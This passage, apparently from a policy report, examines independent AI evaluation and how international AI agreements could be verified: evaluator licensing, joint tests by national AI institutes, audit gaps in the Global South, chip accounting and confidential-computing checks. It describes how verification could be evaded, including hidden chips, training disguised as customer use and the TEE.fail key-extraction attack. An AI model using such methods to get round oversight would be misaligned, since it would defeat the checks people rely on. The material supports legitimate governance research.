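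Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because it licenses evaluators without writing detailed technical standards into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, is more cautious in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It thinks outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But licensing alone does not solve two problems CDT warns about: assessors often can't measure what they want to measure, and people disagree about which risks matter most.

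Supporters of a public regulator object that private certifiers would make decisions that belong to elected governments. A regulator doesn't need to win clients, can compel companies to provide evidence, and answers to courts and legislators. Compulsory pre-release review by the NSA would provide some of this public oversight for security risks. Supporters of IVOs answer that governments can't hire enough experts and that political appointees can interfere with a regulator. CAISI's small staff and the White House's removal of its director lend some support to both concerns.

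Aviation doesn't settle the argument, because the FAA relies heavily on the companies it regulates and has long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. Boeing and the FAA both failed to recognise the danger of new flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then tightened the FAA's control over those employees. A public regulator for AI would probably have to delegate too, whether to independent verification organisations or to developers' own staff, and it would need enough engineers of its own to notice when the people it relied on were wrong.

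## Verification shared between countries

A country can license excellent evaluators and still depend on what other countries do. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, may use a model that a company trained in California and tested mainly in English. A legal limit on AI development in Britain would achieve little if companies elsewhere could ignore it. Countries could share test methods, divide up the work of testing, and check whether each is keeping its agreements. Each government would prefer the others to pay, but the harm this does depends on how their contributions combine.

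### Best shots, weakest links and sums

If ten countries each give $1 million to a fund for testing AI models, the fund has $10 million. Economists usually assume that contributions to a public good add up like this. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, everyone benefits from the largest contribution, and smaller ones add nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only what the smallest contribution provides. For example, if each landowner on an island builds part of a sea wall, the lowest part determines how high a flood the island can withstand.

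| Rule | What everyone gets if three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 | Example in AI verification | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | Running tests on many models in many languages | Everyone, in shares that reflect what they can afford |
| Best shot | 9 | Inventing a test method | Whoever is best at it, with money from the other users |
| Weakest link | 2 | Checking an agreement to limit AI development | Each party, with rich ones helping those that can't afford it |

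Suppose a better way to detect hidden abilities in AI models would cost $8 million to invent and be worth $3 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $30 million, but none would pay alone. If it were worth $10 million to each, any of them would pay if it had to, but all might wait for another to pay. Hirshleifer found that countries acting separately undersupply best-shot goods even more than ordinary public goods. It would make sense for the others to pay the country with the best researchers, or two or three countries if nobody knows whose method will work. At present, users around the world get Inspect free because British taxpayers paid for it.

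An agreement to limit AI development depends heavily on the country where inspections are weakest. Suppose inspectors would detect a secret breach 90 per cent of the time in nine countries and 20 per cent of the time in the tenth. A company that wanted to cheat would go to the tenth, and better inspections in the other nine wouldn't stop it. Weak inspections matter less in countries without large data centres, though a company could ship chips to one of them.

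Hirshleifer found that the shortage is milder for weakest-link goods, because a country that neglects its part itself loses the benefit. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported both predictions. But a government that secretly wants to break an agreement gains from weak inspections. Even honest governments may all settle for poor checks, since none gains from improving its own while the others stay weak. The theoretical paper *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that suitable institutions can increase contributions to goods that resemble either type.

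### Who tests AI in the Global South

A test in Kiswahili does little for people who speak Telugu, so the world's capacity to run tests is mostly the sum of what individual countries can do. According to Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025), Rachel Adams, who runs the Africa-based Global Center on AI Governance, told a panel in July 2025 that testing before release takes place in the few parts of the world with the money and skills for it. She added that the people who design a model often design its benchmarks too.

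In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published audits and assessments by outsiders of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past ten years, and only ten to fifteen under stricter definitions. They found no full audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin American governments alone, and a British government study counted 524 firms that sell AI assurance in the UK.

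The rest of their evidence comes from their own organisation, Eticas. It includes three audits in Latin America, a set of rapid assessments during the pandemic, a regional study for the United Nations, and thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. One audit examined a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. Its reported accuracy score was 0.94, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But that measure summarises performance across every threshold for raising an alert. At the threshold officials used, the system detected 73 per cent of the children it was meant to find.

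The model was meant to predict which children would enter a protection programme that separates them from their families. About 300 in every 100,000 children do. Out of 100,000 children, the system flags the 5,000 with the highest scores, including about 219 of the 300. It misses the other 81, and a social worker who trusts the 0.94 figure may not look for them. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data included no children of those ages.

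Eticas delivered this audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it, including the international funder that had paid for the system, never published it. The Inter-American Development Bank did publish a less alarming audit of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. That audit found that the system tended to underestimate the risk to women aged 18 to 39.

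Galdon Clavell and Magaard also report that evaluators have few or no benchmarks for most African languages, or for the regional varieties of Spanish, Portuguese and Asian languages that people use with deployed systems. A clinic's chatbot could pass every available test and still misunderstand how local patients describe pain. Similarly, studies of commercial face and speech recognition in India found that systems that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse with Indian faces and voices.

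Most accredited certifiers for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 are also in the Global North, as are almost all the bodies that accredit them. A company in Ghana that wants a certificate will probably have to hire a foreign firm. The certificate covers the company's management and paperwork rather than what its AI system does.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main cause is a lack of funded demand, and that skills would develop if somebody paid for audits. They know of no major funder that requires an independent evaluation, although development banks and charities spend an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development. Reserving 2 per cent of that spending for evaluation would provide $7 million to $12 million a year, roughly what Congress gives the AI testing centre at NIST. The teams in the thirteen lighter assessments cooperated willingly, but fixing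 the problems earned them no certificate, contract or extra money.

The main proposed remedy is for funders to make independent evaluation a condition of every grant or loan, include its cost in the project's budget, and require in advance that the results be published. Funders would also pay for tests that work with any company's model. Governments could impose similar conditions when they buy AI systems, regional bodies could accredit local evaluators, and neighbouring countries could pool tests in shared languages.

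Publication seems the most important of these conditions, because a bank may not want people to know that a system it financed works badly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite some encouraging evidence from medicine. In a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 to 8 per cent after researchers had to register their trials in advance. Other changes in medicine could explain part of the fall, but it suggests that people report results differently when disappointing ones are harder to hide.

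The paper has weaknesses as evidence. Eticas sells audits, so it would gain from the remedy it proposes, and outsiders can't check the unpublished reports. The paper's claim that money is the root problem is also hard to reconcile with its account of weak public institutions as the "binding constraint". A better landslide warning won't save anyone if no official can take it to the village. Audits would reveal such failures, but funders would have to spend more to fix them.

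### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have begun to share some of this work through NAAIMES, the network of national AI institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member, nor is any country in Latin America or South Asia. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name at a later meeting in San Diego. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

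The network has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in November 2024, on a version of Meta's Llama model. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two honest institutes might disagree about the same model.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The language models that marked the answers also disagreed with human reviewers to varying degrees, so an institute that relied on automatic marking could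 misjudge a model in a language its staff don't speak.

Working together saved the institutes effort. Testing two models on about 600 prompts per language produced roughly 1,200 answers in each language. If a reviewer needs five minutes per answer, one language takes 100 hours. A single institute reviewing all ten languages would have needed 1,000 hours and fluent speakers of each.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or assist fraud. A second strand tested how well agents carry out cyber attacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The institutes were more interested in learning how to test agents than in ranking them. The UK AI Security Institute lists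 participants from nine members, not including the United States, but Japan AISI counts ten countries across the second and third exercises. If the United States did not take part, the network lacked the government with the best access to most leading developers.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping proper logs. The French institute separately advised evaluators with little money to first identify which result would change someone's decision, and to start with a cheap test.

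The guidance is a best-shot good that evaluators everywhere can use, and the joint tests combine the work of several countries. But the network can't make developers submit models or governments publish results. Its exercises show that institutes on good terms can improve their methods together, which is much easier than getting rivals to accept one another's findings.

### The consortium proposed in 2023

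*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body with much more power. Developers and third-party evaluators would belong to it, and it would advise governments. It would accredit evaluators for particular risks, such as biological weapons, and divide the evaluation of each advanced model among them. It would also fix the fees, to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators and evaluators from all choosing the best-paid subjects. If an evaluator found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would warn the others and coordinate a response, perhaps including a pause in training.

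The number of accredited evaluators would be small. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect competition for places to keep standards high, but this would work only if the consortium could recognise good evaluators. Limited places and fixed fees could also protect established firms from better newcomers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal might need an exemption from American competition law.

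Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open how the consortium would be funded. Fees from developers could pay for it but might give them influence over it, and a government that funded it could threaten to withdraw its money. They therefore look to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where members contribute in proportion to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Large contributors have occasionally tried to get more influence there, mostly without success.

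The proposal also lists ways the consortium could fail. It might become a lobby for its members, lose its best staff to AI companies, or depend too heavily on one contributor. Companies might join to learn from the others without sharing anything. The consortium would also need many more countries than an ordinary certification scheme does. People can avoid food that another country lets in with a false organic label, but they can't avoid the effects of a dangerous model that another country allows.

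The plan was to collect comments, hold a workshop, raise money and then set up the consortium. Three years later, no body has all the proposed powers, though several organisations do some of the proposed work. The network of institutes runs joint tests and writes guidance. The AI Evaluator Forum has drafted common terms for access to companies. AVERI, a non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is working on auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). None of them can assign an evaluator to a developer that refuses. Only governments could grant that power, and they would want to know that their rivals had accepted the same rule.

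### What an AI agreement would have to check

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations without international supervision. To check this, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what each data centre contains and what its chips are doing.

Chips are the easiest to count, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could compare factory records, sales records and the serial numbers in each data centre. A chip could also help confirm its location by answering a coded message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres from the sender. This works only if nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another machine.

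Small gaps in the count could matter. If a country hid 2 per cent of its million advanced chips, and each did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the 20,000 hidden chips could complete 10²⁶ calculations in about four months. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a data centre of that size, but the country could put the chips in an existing factory or spread them over several sites.

Even at a declared data centre, an inspector can't tell by looking whether a chip is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, summarising its 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, says that a person standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The report covers five types of AI agreement. Those that resemble older agreements about sensitive information or dual-use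 materials are about as easy to verify as the older ones, but agreements that regulate what computers calculate require new methods.

### Proving a claim without revealing the data

Confidential computing, the most developed of these methods, lets an outside evaluator test a model inside a sealed part of a chip without receiving a copy. Under an agreement between countries, each side would first inspect the checking program to make sure that it outputs only the agreed result. The program cannot retain secrets it processes, as a human inspector might.

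An agreement may also cover work that a data centre finished months ago. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a way to check it using cryptographic commitments, which are codes that fix a record without revealing it. A cryptographic hash is the usual kind. The procedure could work as follows:

1. While the data centre is running, special hardware computes a hash of each piece of work, including the data, the program and the result. It sends only the hashes to the other country.
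2. Later, the other country chooses some of the hashes at random.
3. The data centre's owner takes the matching records to a neutral data centre that both countries guard.
4. Computers there compute the hashes again. If the owner has changed a record, its hash won't match.
5. The agreed program repeats some of the work and tests whether it followed the rules.
6. Only the answer leaves the building.

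The other country would only need to check a random sample of the work. If the data centre did 10,000 pieces of work and 100 broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 100. The owner would learn which pieces to bring only after committing to all of them, so it couldn't prepare convincing substitutes.

The inspecting country may have secrets too, such as test questions about biological weapons. The neutral data centre would therefore need to hide the test from the country being inspected and the model from the inspecting country.

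The parts of this system are at very different stages:

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | In everyday use |
| Confidential computing | On sale in recent AI chips, and suitable for ordinary commercial secrets |
| Tests that keep both sides' data private | Demonstrated by organisations that were willing to cooperate |
| Hardware that records a data centre's work for a rival country | Early designs and small pilots |
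| A neutral data centre for state secrets | Not built |

In the demonstration, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined (a non-profit that develops privacy software) showed that several organisations could inspect a program together and run it on one another's private data. Harack thinks governments and companies could use this approach on a large scale today. That is plausible for a developer that wants to cooperate with a regulator, but the demonstration doesn't show how well the method would resist a country trying to cheat.

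Harack doubts that present confidential computing would withstand an attack by the United States or China. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the secret keys that confidential computing relies on. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the country being inspected would normally own under an AI agreement. Some researchers therefore propose putting recording devices on the cables between chips, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

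Repeating the work raises further problems. The same calculation can produce slightly different results on different chips, so the checking program has to allow small differences without letting a cheat exploit them. A cheat might also disguise training as ordinary customer use. The neutral data centre can't check work done on a hidden chip if nobody has computed a hash of that work, so inspectors would still have to count chips.

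Harack suggests that developers could use confidential computing to show that their models won't lie to regulators. This seems too optimistic, because confidential computing can prove only that a test ran, and no test yet reliably shows that a model is honest.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a system suitable for the most sensitive secrets may take a few years of intense effort. Harack co-wrote the report, so the two sources don't provide independent estimates. If the estimates are right, governments that wait for a crisis before funding the work may have an agreement ready long before they can check compliance with it.

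### Who would pay for the tools

Companies already pay for some of the technology because their customers want it. A bank, for example, may use confidential computing to keep its data from the company that runs its servers. But commercial customers rarely need protection from a foreign intelligence service with physical access to the machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that industry alone will reach the security that states demand in arms control.

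A single country may not pay for verification research that would benefit many countries. Suppose a £100 million research programme would raise the chance of a useful AI agreement by 1 percentage point, and the agreement would be worth £5 billion to each of ten countries. Each country would gain £50 million on average, half the cost of the programme, while the ten together would gain £500 million. A company has even less reason to pay, because its rivals would benefit from an agreement as much as it would.

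When one country builds a good tool, the others also have to trust it. Chinese officials would be foolish to accept an American device in their data centres without taking it apart, as American officials would be with a Chinese device. Research on hardware may be a best-shot good, but every party needs enough experts to examine the result. An agreement would therefore be hard to reach if only one side had paid for research.

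In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By late August it had more than 1,300 signatories. The letter is unusual evidence of demand for these tools, because many of the signatories work on the systems that a pacing agreement would slow down, but it doesn't commit their employers to fund anything.

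tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that the world has so far spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements, perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. About 15 engineers work on it full time, in fewer than a dozen projects. These are rough estimates by someone with an interest in the answer. The author runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that is building a pilot, and openly says so. The essay argues that a £10 million programme would put Britain in the lead, which shows how small the field is even if the true total is twice the estimate.

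It recommends that UK AISI review existing pilots, try to disguise training as customer use, give grants to outside groups and create its own verification team. It also suggests experiments in British data centres, like the mock weapons inspections Britain carried out at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990. UK AISI has the necessary links to AI companies and cyber security experts. But China might not see a close American ally as neutral, so Britain would do better to involve Chinese researchers early than to offer them a finished system.

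These are proposals, and public spending on the problem remains very small. UK AISI took part in the OpenMined demonstration, but according to the essay, no government was known to have helped write a public study of tools for pacing AI development. Neither the letter nor the essay has yet led to a large public programme for verifying AI agreements. The field still relies mainly on a few non-profits, university researchers and small companies.

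### The test-ban monitoring network

The best example of countries jointly funding verification is the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. More than 300 of the network's planned 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories now operate. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, sea and air, or test the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

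The network cost about $1 billion to build, and the organisation that runs it spends roughly $130 million a year. Member states pay on a scale based on the United Nations' own, which reflects national income. The United States' share is more than a fifth of the budget, while the poorest countries each owe a little over $1,000 a year. The common budget pays for most of the stations, including many in countries that couldn't have afforded them. This deals sensibly with the weakest-link problem, because a gap in the network would endanger rich countries too.

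Every member has the right to all the data, however little it pays. A member's own scientists can check the organisation's conclusions, so it doesn't have to trust an American or Russian announcement. Members also use the data for other purposes, such as tsunami warnings, which gives countries that don't fear a nuclear test another reason to contribute.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, because eight of the countries that must ratify it haven't and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's organisation therefore can't carry out on-site inspections, but its members already fund it, and its monitoring stations have operated for decades. Governments could likewise fund AI verification before they agree on any limits. The monitoring network also benefited from earlier cooperation. An international group of scientists spent 20 years developing and testing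 ways to share seismic data, and in 1988 American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites.

Scientists can measure the vibrations from a large underground explosion in another country without that country's permission, but training an AI model produces no such signal. Heat and electricity use may reveal a data centre, but not what it is computing, so AI inspectors would need much more cooperation from the country they were checking.

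The rule on sharing data would have to change as well. The test-ban organisation can give its raw measurements to every member because ground vibrations seldom contain valuable secrets. The records of an AI training run, however, might let a competitor copy the model. Members of an AI agreement could instead share the checking program, the hashes and the final answers, but a small country would have to trust that the neutral data centre had worked properly. It could send its own experts to inspect the building and the program, and the common budget would need to pay for them.

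Unlike the treaty's ban on all nuclear explosions, an AI limit would also need regular revision as training methods improve. If better methods halve the number of calculations needed to train a dangerous model every year, a limit of 10²⁶ calculations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years to provide the same protection. A violator could then train such a model in the same time with only about 600 hidden chips, instead of the 20,000 in the earlier example.
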